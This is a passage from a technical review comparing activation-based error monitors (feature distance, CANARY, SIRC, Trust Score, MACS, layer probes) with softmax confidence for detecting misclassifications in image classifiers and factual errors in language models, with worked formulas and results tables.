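| 45,000 | Train the network |
| 2,000 | Choose the best version of the network from the training run |
| 1,000 | Define typical activations for each class |
| 1,000 | Fit combinations of scores and list candidate thresholds |
| 1,000 | Check the error rate at each threshold |

An image used to compute a class average lies closer to that average than a new image would. Measuring distances on images left out of the average avoids this bias.

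To define typical activations, the experiment uses only the 931 reference images that the network labels correctly. It rescales each of the 512 activations in the feature vector by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over these images. The rescaled activations are written u, and their average for the predicted class is c. The score for a new image is

distance = √( (1/512) Σ (u_j − c_j)² )

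An image that differs from its predicted class's mean by half a standard deviation in every activation has a distance of 0.5. The average distance was 0.558 for correct predictions and 0.714 for wrong ones. Individual distances had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the two groups overlap considerably.

The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.822 for distance and 0.923 for softmax confidence. Softmax entropy also scored 0.923 and ranked the images almost identically to confidence. A fusion of confidence, entropy and distance scored 0.881. The counts of caught errors make these differences more concrete:

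| Images flagged | Caught by confidence | Caught by distance | Caught by the fusion | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 247 | 422 | 71 |
| 2,000 | 610 | 439 | 537 | 142 |
| 3,000 | 665 | 551 | 597 | 212 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 660 | 674 | 354 |

Flagging the 1,000 images with the largest feature distance catches more than three times as many errors as flagging 1,000 images at random. Many errors therefore have somewhat unusual activations, and the overlap with correct predictions is only partial. But flagging the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax confidence catches 178 more errors than using feature distance, and the classifier already outputs this confidence.

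Flagging 2,000 images by confidence catches 86% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 15%, a difference of 0.71. Confidence depends only on the feature vector, so the ceiling for any monitor that reads this network's feature vectors must be at least 0.71, compared with 0.46 in the two-class example. Distance reaches a difference of at most 0.51 at the cut-offs in the table, so the feature vectors contain much more information about errors than this distance extracts.

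The AUROC gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of CIFAR-10 test images, since resampling them gave a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.110. This interval does not cover variation between training runs, because *ShiftGuard* trained one network once, on one dataset. The paper's distance measure also ignores correlations between activations and treats each class as a single cluster.

### Certified thresholds

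To use a score, engineers need a threshold below which the system accepts predictions. Suppose at most 5% of the accepted predictions may be wrong. With one threshold on entropy, the system accepted its predictions on 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of them (1.8%) were wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because the sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for luck. It is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have only a small chance δ of occurring. If the system accepts m images and none is wrong, the bound U satisfies

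(1 − U)^m = δ

With m = 178 and δ = 5%, U is 1.7%. This bound is valid for a threshold chosen in advance, but *ShiftGuard* chose among 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set), and some would probably look good by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by 315, to about 0.016%, so the chance that any of the 315 bounds is too low is at most 5%. For the 178 error-free images, the correction raises the bound from 1.7% to 4.8%.

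Among the rules with a bound of 5% or less, the procedure picks the one that accepts the most calibration images. The table shows the share of test images it then accepted, with "none" where no rule qualified:

| Calibration images | Confidence | Entropy | Distance | Fusion of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.79% | 70.84% | none | none |
| 500 | 80.36% | 80.56% | none | 67.67% |
| 1,000 | 84.80% | 84.82% | 61.96% | 80.61% |

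With 1,000 calibration images, 2.05% of the predictions accepted using entropy were wrong, compared with 2.21% of those accepted using the fusion. Both rates are well below 5% because the correction makes the bounds conservative.

Errors among the most trusted predictions matter more when labelled images are scarce. To qualify for the 5% target, a rule must accept at least 171 images without an error. With 250 calibration images, confidence accepted 178 before its first error. Distance and the fusion each accepted at least one misclassified image at every threshold that accepted 171 or more, so neither could qualify.

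The guarantee covers the long-run error rate on images from the same source as the calibration set. It does not apply to a single image or to images taken with a changed camera.

### Why adding distance made the ranking worse

The fusion is a logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of error. A weight of zero would have removed distance from the total, and a version with only confidence and entropy scored 0.924. The drop in score therefore comes from how the regression used distance. *ShiftGuard* proposes three explanations but tests none of them.

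One possible explanation is that distance partly repeats what confidence measures. But the correlation between their rankings was only 0.39, and repetition would explain why distance adds little, not why it does harm.

A better explanation is that most predictions have nearly the same confidence. The average was 0.981, so the differences among confident predictions are tiny, even though they help separate right predictions from wrong ones. Distance varies much more among these images and can easily change their order. Take two images with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99, where the remaining probability for each goes to a single class. With the published weights, the fusion ranks the first image as more suspect if its distance is greater by more than about 0.10, which is less than one standard deviation of the distances.

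The results fit this explanation. Among the 5,000 predictions ranked highest by each score, 8 are errors for confidence and 34 for the fusion. Among the top 9,000, the counts are almost equal, at 283 and 286. The regression's training data also contained only 76 errors, and it was fitted to predict probabilities, not to produce the best ranking.

The third explanation is that a better distance measure would have helped. *ShiftGuard* did not test the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest training images, but earlier comparisons included them.

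### Two large comparisons from 2022

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) compared scores that separate research fields had developed for detecting errors, rejecting uncertain predictions and recognising foreign images. Researchers had mostly tested distance scores on foreign images, even when they said they aimed to catch a classifier's mistakes.

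They measured the Mahalanobis distance in a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, which had been pre-trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs for errors on ordinary test images, averaged over five runs or more for every dataset except BREEDS, which had two:

| Images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.904 |
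| CIFAR-100 | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| BREEDS (broad groups of ImageNet objects) | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 0.981 | 0.779 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.865 | 0.677 |

Feature distance had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on all six datasets, by between 0.04 and 0.20. Its AUROC of 0.904 on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 0.822 in *ShiftGuard*, but the networks differ, so the improvement may not be due to the better distance measure.

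Distance often did better than confidence on classes the network had never seen. When Jaeger and colleagues left some digits out of the SVHN training data and tested on them, distance scored 0.973 and confidence 0.938. A comparison limited to images from unseen classes could therefore favour distance, even though it is worse at finding ordinary errors.

On a conventional image network, ConfidNet, the small network that estimates the probability given to the true class, raised the AUROC on the tissue samples from 0.892 to 0.956 but lowered it on the wildlife photographs from 0.891 to 0.708. Confidence can evidently miss information about errors, but a learned score does not reliably recover it.

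A rounding error can make confidence look worse than distance. Computers usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers. When the other classes have a combined probability below about 3 in 100 million, the stored confidence rounds to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding lowered the transformer's AUROC for confidence from 0.949 to 0.859, below the 0.904 for Mahalanobis distance. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or shrinking the logits before applying softmax.

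Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans. They kept the network design and training settings the same wherever possible, so that a score could not look better just because its classifier was more accurate. No score consistently beat softmax confidence.

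One of the nine, TrustScore, uses distances in the feature space of the penultimate layer:

TrustScore = distance to the nearest training image of any other class / distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class

TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest image of another class by the distance to the nearest image of the predicted class, so distances of 6 and 3 give a score of 2. A low score suggests an error. Because the score compares two classes, it measures closeness to the boundary between them more than atypicality.

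TrustScore did well on four of the six collections but significantly worse than confidence on the pneumonia X-rays and the microscope images of kidney cells. When Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the feature vectors, the classes in these two collections looked less well separated. This fits the two-class example, where distance worked when there was a gap between the classes and failed when they overlapped. Where classes mix, an image has near neighbours from both, and the ratio depends heavily on which training images happen to be closest. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were only six collections and the maps distort distances.

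Bernhardt and colleagues report that, at a false-alarm rate of 20%, even the best scores missed a very high share of errors on most of the collections.

### Whether newer scores have changed the ranking

Distance does much better on clean images when a monitor also stores wrong predictions, but newer work has not made plain distance competitive. The table compares Heng and Soh's difference scores, which subtract the distance to known errors, with other scores for three classifiers. It again gives the average error rate among accepted predictions, so lower is better. EVA was trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP classifies by matching images to captions, and DistilBERT is a small language model that rates product reviews.

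| Score | EVA, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.3% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.0% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.0% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| Mahalanobis difference | 2.6% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour difference | 2.6% | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 2.3% | 4.8% | 12.4% |

Both plain distances perform worse than softmax confidence on all three classifiers. The difference scores outperform confidence on the two image classifiers, but so does the gap between the two largest logits, which needs no stored activations or labelled errors. On the review classifier, confidence is best. The difference scores require misclassified training images, which are often scarce.

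Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested another alternative to softmax confidence. They altered each image slightly in six ways, for example by rotating or blurring it, and checked whether the label and confidence stayed the same. Across 201 evaluations, this consistency score was on average worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of networks. In one family its AUROC was 0.057 lower, even though the score needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

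Their explanation is that altering an image changes its predicted label only if the logits move far enough to close the gap between the two largest. The classifier's original output already contains that gap, so the only new information from the test is how far the logits move. Among images with similar gaps, that movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

### Why confidence can win with the same activations

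The classifier computes softmax confidence from the feature vector, so the best possible monitor of that vector would detect errors at least as well as confidence does. A distance score can do worse because it ignores the direction in which an image's features differ from the class average.

The toy network with the classes cat, dog and truck shows the difference. Suppose its correctly recognised cats have an average feature vector of (2, 2), and it labels three new images "cat":

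| Feature vector | Distance from the average cat | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.72 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 0.98 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 0.95 |

The first two images are equally far from the average, but the first is shifted towards "dog" and the second away from it. The third is the farthest from the average. Its high first activation raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. A distance monitor would flag this image first, whereas a confidence monitor would flag the image closest to the boundary.

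The head makes this distinction because training adjusted its weights to separate the classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ten classes give nine independent differences, so the softmax confidence in *ShiftGuard* responds to at most nine directions in a 512-dimensional space. The paper's distance score gives every rescaled activation the same weight, so variation in the other 503 or more directions can hide the signal, as the uninformative activations did in the two-class example.

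Confidence can rank errors well without being accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers that made the same predictions. The first classifier's confidence was its true probability p of being correct, and the second's was 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 90%. Both had the same AUROC, 0.82, because inflating the scores did not change their order. The network in *ShiftGuard* was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on one set of 1,000 images.

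*CORE* (2026), a study of foreign images, points out that a distance measured over the whole feature vector mixes directions that affect confidence with directions that do not. According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, softmax confidence already contains the information about class separation that feature-based detectors measure, so that information adds nothing when a monitor combines the two. If the feature vector can improve on confidence, the extra information is more likely to come from the directions that do not affect confidence.

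## What activations add to softmax confidence on ImageNet and across layers

If activations contain evidence of errors that is missing from softmax confidence, a monitor could find it in directions of the feature vector that barely affect confidence, or in layers before the last. Researchers have searched both, but the gains over confidence have been small or unproven on ordinary test images.

### Directions that barely affect confidence

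In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim start from a geometric argument. Softmax confidence is a single number, so at any feature vector it rises fastest in one direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves it almost unchanged. The feature vector of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, has 768 entries, so small steps in 767 of 768 independent directions barely change confidence.

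In the toy network, the first activation is close to such a direction, because it raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally. Moving from (2, 1) to (4, 1) doubles this activation but raises confidence only from 0.72 to 0.73. If the classifier made more mistakes at (4, 1) than at (2, 1), a monitor that reads only confidence would miss the difference.

Softmax confidence omits information about the features even when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ViT-B/16 computes more logits than it has features. The logits can therefore preserve the whole feature vector, but the monitor loses information when it reduces them to one probability.

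The figure of 767 is less serious than it sounds, because any smooth single-number score is blind in the same sense, including the distance to a class average and even the true probability of error. The argument shows only that confidence could miss something, and Shin and Kim accept that an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

### How CANARY combines confidence with distance

Shin and Kim's monitor, CANARY, builds its record from the training images that the classifier labels correctly. It first finds the principal components of their feature vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. On ViT-B/16, it removes the 512 largest components and keeps the remaining 256 dimensions. Shin and Kim reason that the classes differ mainly along the removed directions, which confidence already reflects.

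When the classifier labels a new image "cat", CANARY compares its remainder with those of the recognised training cats and records the distance to the 100th nearest. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference. The percentile for confidence, s_m, is the share of those images with confidence no higher than the new image's. The percentile for the remainder, s_r, is the share with a larger distance. Both are low for suspicious images, and CANARY combines them as

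score = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim choose the weight w on clean validation images, which gives 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network. Suppose an image ranks in the middle on both confidence and distance, and its remainder then changes so that only 1% of correct predictions have a larger distance. Its score falls as much as if its confidence had dropped from the 50th percentile to the 41st with a weight of 0.95, or to the 9th with a weight of 0.70.

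Shin and Kim tested how much class distances duplicate confidence by comparing distances to the predicted class with distances to the whole training set. Using the predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. An image predicted to be a cat but far from the recognised cats often lies near another class, where confidence is already low.

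Removing the principal components matters less than this reasoning suggests. When Shin and Kim varied the number removed from none to 90% of the feature dimensions, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, another transformer, CANARY improves on confidence by 0.008, and removing up to 512 components changed its AUROC by less than 0.001. A neighbour distance on the whole feature vector would have worked about as well on Swin-B, provided it used only the predicted class.

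### Results on shifted and clean images

The main test uses 77 altered or unusual sets of ImageNet images. Of these, 75 apply 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. All the images show known classes, so the classifier can be right or wrong about each. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors:

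| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, CANARY's AUROC is 0.0008 higher than that of softmax confidence. Out of 10,000 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, CANARY would correctly order about eight more. On EfficientNet-B4 it would correctly order about 88 more, and on ImageNet-R alone the AUROC rises from 0.813 to 0.841.

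CANARY's gain over confidence tends to be larger where confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions less well on clean images. Shin and Kim tested a second ViT-B/16 that differed from the first only in its fine-tuning. Confidence had a clean AUROC of 0.865 for this version, against 0.878 for the first, and CANARY's average gain on the shifted images was 0.0042 instead of 0.0008. Across five networks, adding the remainder lowered AUROC in only 6 of 385 comparisons, and by at most 0.0002.

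The Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.5 on ViT-B/16, so the network's errors tended to lie closer to a class average than its correct predictions did, contrary to the atypicality assumption. But the same distance on the same network scored 0.80 on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, so the result depends heavily on the images as well as the network.

For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the remainder was almost uninformative, detecting errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57 on its own. Adding it to confidence raised the average AUROC on damaged CIFAR-100 images from 0.792 to 0.796 for one network and from 0.787 to 0.788 for the other. Shin and Kim connect this with the convolutional design, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the remainder reached 0.72 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which is also convolutional.

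These averages are all for shifted images. On clean ImageNet validation images, the remainder alone had an AUROC of 0.747 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.878 for confidence. The directions outside the main components therefore contain evidence of ordinary errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* gives no result for the combined score on clean images. However, the weight that ranked clean images best, 0.95, leaves the remainder little influence.

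Part of the 0.747 may reflect which class the classifier predicted rather than how unusual the image is. Shin and Kim found that classes whose recognised images are more spread out also have more errors, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. CANARY calculates its percentiles from all classes together, so an ordinary member of a spread-out class can get a large distance. Some classes are much harder than others. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* recognised 97.1% of automobiles but only 83.7% of cats. A monitor could use a table of error rates by class to account for these differences, without reading any activations.

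CANARY cannot detect an error when the image is truly typical of the wrong class, because the image's remainder is normal and the confidence is high. The CANARY paper acknowledges this limit but argues that such images are only some of the hard ones, because CANARY still outperforms confidence alone on ImageNet-A. On ViT-B/16, that improvement is only from 0.684 to 0.687, which is weak evidence that many of the errors can be detected from the activations.

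### Two earlier scores, SIRC and the Trust Score

An older combination treats confidence more cautiously. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed SIRC for systems that should reject both wrong predictions and foreign images. With their recommended settings, it amounts to

doubt = (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−(z + 3)))

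Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an image's second score, which is lower for foreign images, lies above the average for familiar images. At the average, the second factor is 1.05, so doubt is almost the same as one minus confidence. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and 8.4 at five. A prediction with a confidence of 0.9 would have a doubt of 0.105, 0.2 or 0.84 in these three cases. Familiar images rarely score so far below their average, so SIRC hardly changes their order.

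This caution suits the second scores that Xia and Bouganis chose, which are the size of the feature vector and the negative size of its residual, the part outside the main directions of variation. On clean images from 200 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, feature size detected errors with an AUROC of 0.481 and the residual with 0.476, both slightly worse than guessing, while confidence reached 0.904. Including either score lowered SIRC's AUROC for errors by less than 0.002. With the residual, SIRC raised the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 0.910 to 0.926.

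On a ResNet-50, CANARY's remainder detected errors on clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.476 for SIRC's residual. SIRC measures only the residual's size, whereas CANARY compares it with residuals from the predicted class. The gap fits Shin and Kim's finding that the choice of reference group matters most when distance is used alone, although the two experiments used different classes and differently trained networks.

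On the 77 shifted sets, the residual version of SIRC scored 0.847 on ViT-B/16, slightly below confidence. On ResNet-50, residual SIRC (0.841), CANARY (0.840) and confidence (0.839) were effectively tied.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the Trust Score, which is the ratio of distances used in the medical image comparison, computed after removing training images in sparse regions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a low score means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't help detect the errors in the two-class example, where the classifier is already the best possible one and still mislabels 15.9% of inputs.

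Jiang and colleagues found that the Trust Score detects errors better than confidence on data with a low or moderate number of dimensions, but works less well on high-dimensional features. Shin and Kim's averages on ImageNet are consistent with this, though the Trust Score still does better in some cases. For example, with DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without class labels, the Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.860 on blurred images, compared with 0.848 for confidence.

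### What earlier layers can add

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a later layer can lose information about the image but cannot gain any. In principle, a monitor could therefore do at least as well with all of an earlier layer's activations as with the penultimate layer's, and best with the image itself. But a monitor that starts from the pixels has to solve much of the problem that the classifier got wrong. An intermediate layer helps only if it keeps information that the penultimate layer has dropped, in a form that a simple monitor can use.

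Researchers have mostly tested this by training small classifiers on each layer and measuring their accuracy. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), classifiers trained on intermediate layers did better on shifted images than ones trained on the penultimate layer, and the intermediate activations changed less under the shift. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the last layers of a pre-trained vision transformer become less useful as new images differ more from its training images.

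Fine-tuning removes this advantage. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that after a transformer was fine-tuned on the new images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. A classifier working on the kind of images it was trained on is closer to this case, so these experiments give little reason to expect earlier layers to reveal its ordinary errors. The experiments also measured accuracy rather than error detection.

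Earlier layers can help detect foreign images. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) average an image's similarity to the closest class over several layers. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method had an average AUROC of 0.950 for detecting foreign images, compared with 0.908 for softmax confidence. They did not test it on the classifier's own errors.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) did test ordinary errors. Its method, MACS, compresses the activations at each of many layers and sorts them into clusters. It uses the classes of the training images in each cluster to estimate which class a new image resembles at that layer. These estimates form a map of how the decision developed through the network. MACS compares this map with the typical map for confident, correct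 predictions of the same class.

The table gives AUROCs for two classifiers on CIFAR-100. For comparison, it includes errors caused by PGD, an attack that alters an image slightly until the classifier is confidently wrong:

| Score | Ordinary errors, VGG16 | Ordinary errors, ViT-B/16 | PGD attack, VGG16 | PGD attack, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
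| MACS | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The attack makes softmax confidence useless by design, but the activations across layers still show that something is wrong. For ordinary errors, confidence is better than MACS at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones, even though MACS uses activations from 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16.

The order reverses at one practical threshold, where 5% of correct predictions trigger false alarms. There, MACS caught 37% of the errors on VGG16 and 45% on ViT-B/16, compared with 35% and 43% for confidence. The difference on ViT-B/16 is roughly 27 of its 1,336 errors. Capelli and colleagues use MACS in place of confidence, so their results do not show whether combining the two would catch more errors.

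### A study of frequencies across layers

Arunan J argues that errors disturb the way activations change from layer to layer and that later layers hide the disturbance. The study reads activations at five points in a ResNet-50, treats them as signals, like sound recordings, and calculates the strength of each frequency at each point. "Spectral drift" is the distance between the frequency profiles at successive points.

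The measured difference is very small. Average drift was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 1. The study reports an effect size of d = 0.16, which means that the averages are 0.16 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.113) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference is statistically significant because the test included about 10,000 images, but that does not make it useful for finding individual errors. In *ShiftGuard*, the average feature distances of wrong and correct predictions were about 1.1 standard deviations apart.

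The study's trained detector appears far better on average, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its three training runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.96 and none scored close to that average. The detector uses a small network to read frequencies and other summaries of the activations in layer order. In the setting where one run scored 0.909, removing the frequency features raised the AUROC to 0.958. This seems to count against a theory based on frequencies, but runs vary so much that comparing single runs shows little either way. On the smaller ResNet-18, the detector scored 0.519.

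The training and evaluation data may also overlap. The study trains the detector on correct and wrong predictions from the "validation set", uses validation results to decide when to stop training, and reports the detector's performance on validation errors. It describes no separate images for a final test. If the same images served all three purposes, the detector could have memorised which predictions were wrong. It has 1.3 million adjustable parameters, while a classifier with 94% accuracy makes only about 600 errors on 10,000 images.

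The comparison with softmax confidence is also unreliable, because the baseline of 0.505 is far below what others find on CIFAR-10. Almost every other standard score in the study is also close to 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.327. Arunan J attributes these results to the difficulty of separating right from wrong predictions within one distribution. But other researchers have found confidence useful for the same task, so a fault in the data or the evaluation seems more likely.

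### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

A classifier's mistake can arise in the layers that compute the feature vector or in the head that follows them. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two kinds of mistake in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They call all the layers up to the feature vector the encoder.

The method uses a linear map trained to turn a ResNet-18 feature vector into an approximation of the vector that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would produce for the same image. The ResNet's features can then be classified by comparing the converted vector with CLIP's vectors for captions of each class. Suppose the ResNet labels a ship "dog". If the converted vector matches the caption for a ship, the ResNet's features still contained the right answer, and the mistake counts as a head error.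 If it matches the caption for another class, such as "frog", the mistake counts as an encoder error. The test requires CLIP to classify the original image correctly.

The ResNet mislabelled 163 of 5,000 test photographs from RIVAL10, an ImageNet subset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. CLIP labelled 145 of those 163 correctly. On these 145, the ResNet made 84 head errors and 61 encoder errors. Under an attack that caused the ResNet to mislabel every image, the share of encoder errors was much higher, at 93%.

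Hu and colleagues checked the method by damaging the network in known places:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two results are as expected. But when a single block of the encoder was damaged, the method attributed most of the errors to the head, so the split between 84 and 61 is only approximate.

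The head errors suggest that the feature vector sometimes supports the right answer when the classifier gives a wrong one. The map and the captions in effect form a second head that uses the same features. The test with the damaged head implies that this second head was correct on 98% of the images counted there, so it is about as accurate as the original. An alarm for every disagreement between the two heads would have caught at least the 84 head errors, or about half of the 163 mistakes. However, two accurate heads are most likely to disagree near the boundary between classes, where softmax confidence is also low. Hu and colleagues do not compare the head errors with confidence, so a monitor using softmax confidence may have caught the same mistakes.

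They used trucks to test whether head errors resemble correct predictions of the same true class. With CLIP, they checked whether one concept, such as wheels, was more strongly present in the ResNet's features than another, such as ears. Across 324 such comparisons, the rate at which each held differed from the rate for recognised trucks by an average of 0.077 for the 14 head errors and 0.115 for the eight encoder errors. This is consistent with the idea that features in a head error are nearly normal for the true class. But rates based on eight images vary more by chance than rates based on 14, which could account for much of the gap.

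Hu and colleagues also used these comparisons to build a runtime monitor, which checks whether a new image's pattern is closer to that of correct predictions or to that of errors. They built it with three quarters of the test set and evaluated it on the rest, which contained only about 40 errors. Overall, the monitor passed 95.1% of correct predictions but caught 16.3% of errors. The catch rates reported for the ten individual classes range from 50% to 100%. Any weighted average of those rates must be at least 50%, so the published figures are inconsistent and don't establish how well the monitor works.

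## Wrong answers that language models recall like facts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, its final linear layer gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Choosing the next token is therefore classification with one class per token, and the feature vector is the last layer's activations at the latest token in the text.

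Some factual errors come from the same learned associations as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that even probes trained on labelled examples could barely distinguish these errors from correct answers using the model's activations. Other researchers have trained probes that detect some confident errors, mostly in calculation and reasoning.

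### One association, two answers

The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model uses this link to answer both that Obama studied in Chicago, which they treat as correct, and that he was born there, which is wrong. (He was born in Honolulu, and he taught in Chicago rather than studied there, so "taught" would make a better example.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still name "Portland" as her birthplace, because the sentence needs a city. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago error associated and the Portland error unassociated.

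The study tested two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 questions based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example is an illustration, not one of the test questions.

To sort the errors, they rely on an account of how models recall facts. Early layers gather what the model has learned about a person at the tokens of the person's name. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, carries this to the end of the question. The upper layers then extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues block the attention from the name and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

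JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p is a token's probability before the blocking and q is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose blocking the name "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.37. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.007.

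The threshold is the average divergence for correct answers. An error above it counts as associated, and any other error as unassociated:

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share is larger for better-known people. For the people whose Wikipedia pages get the fewest views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors were about 29% of the errors. Users probably ask about well-known people more often, which would make associated errors more common in use than in the full set of questions.

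### Detecting the two kinds of error

In LLaMA's upper layers, the feature vectors of correct answers vary widely, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The vectors of associated errors vary just as much. Those of unassociated errors are more alike, at about 0.5, apparently because little information about the person reaches the end of the question, so the vectors mostly reflect the question's wording.

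Cheang and colleagues measured the separation between groups with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when each vector is much closer to its own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. The coefficient was 0.397 between unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

Unassociated errors are distinctive but common. They make up 60% of LLaMA's answers and resemble one another more than correct answers do. A monitor that flags activations that are unusual among all answers might therefore miss them, though Cheang and colleagues did not test one. The two-class example had a similar problem, since its most common activations were the riskiest.

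They trained probes instead. For each kind of error, a probe learned from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and they tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
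| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Asking LLaMA each question five times and checking whether the answers agreed gave 0.62 and 0.84, respectively.

These probes were trained on labelled examples of the errors they were meant to detect. With a cut-off of 0.5, the caught-error rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.79 for unassociated errors but only 0.28 for associated ones. The difficulty therefore also affects monitors that don't work by looking for unusual activations. A better probe might detect more, since each of these was trained on only 2,000 answers.

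The same problem arose in training a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced either unassociated or associated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had produced such errors. But it refused only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors.

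### How far the sorting determines the result

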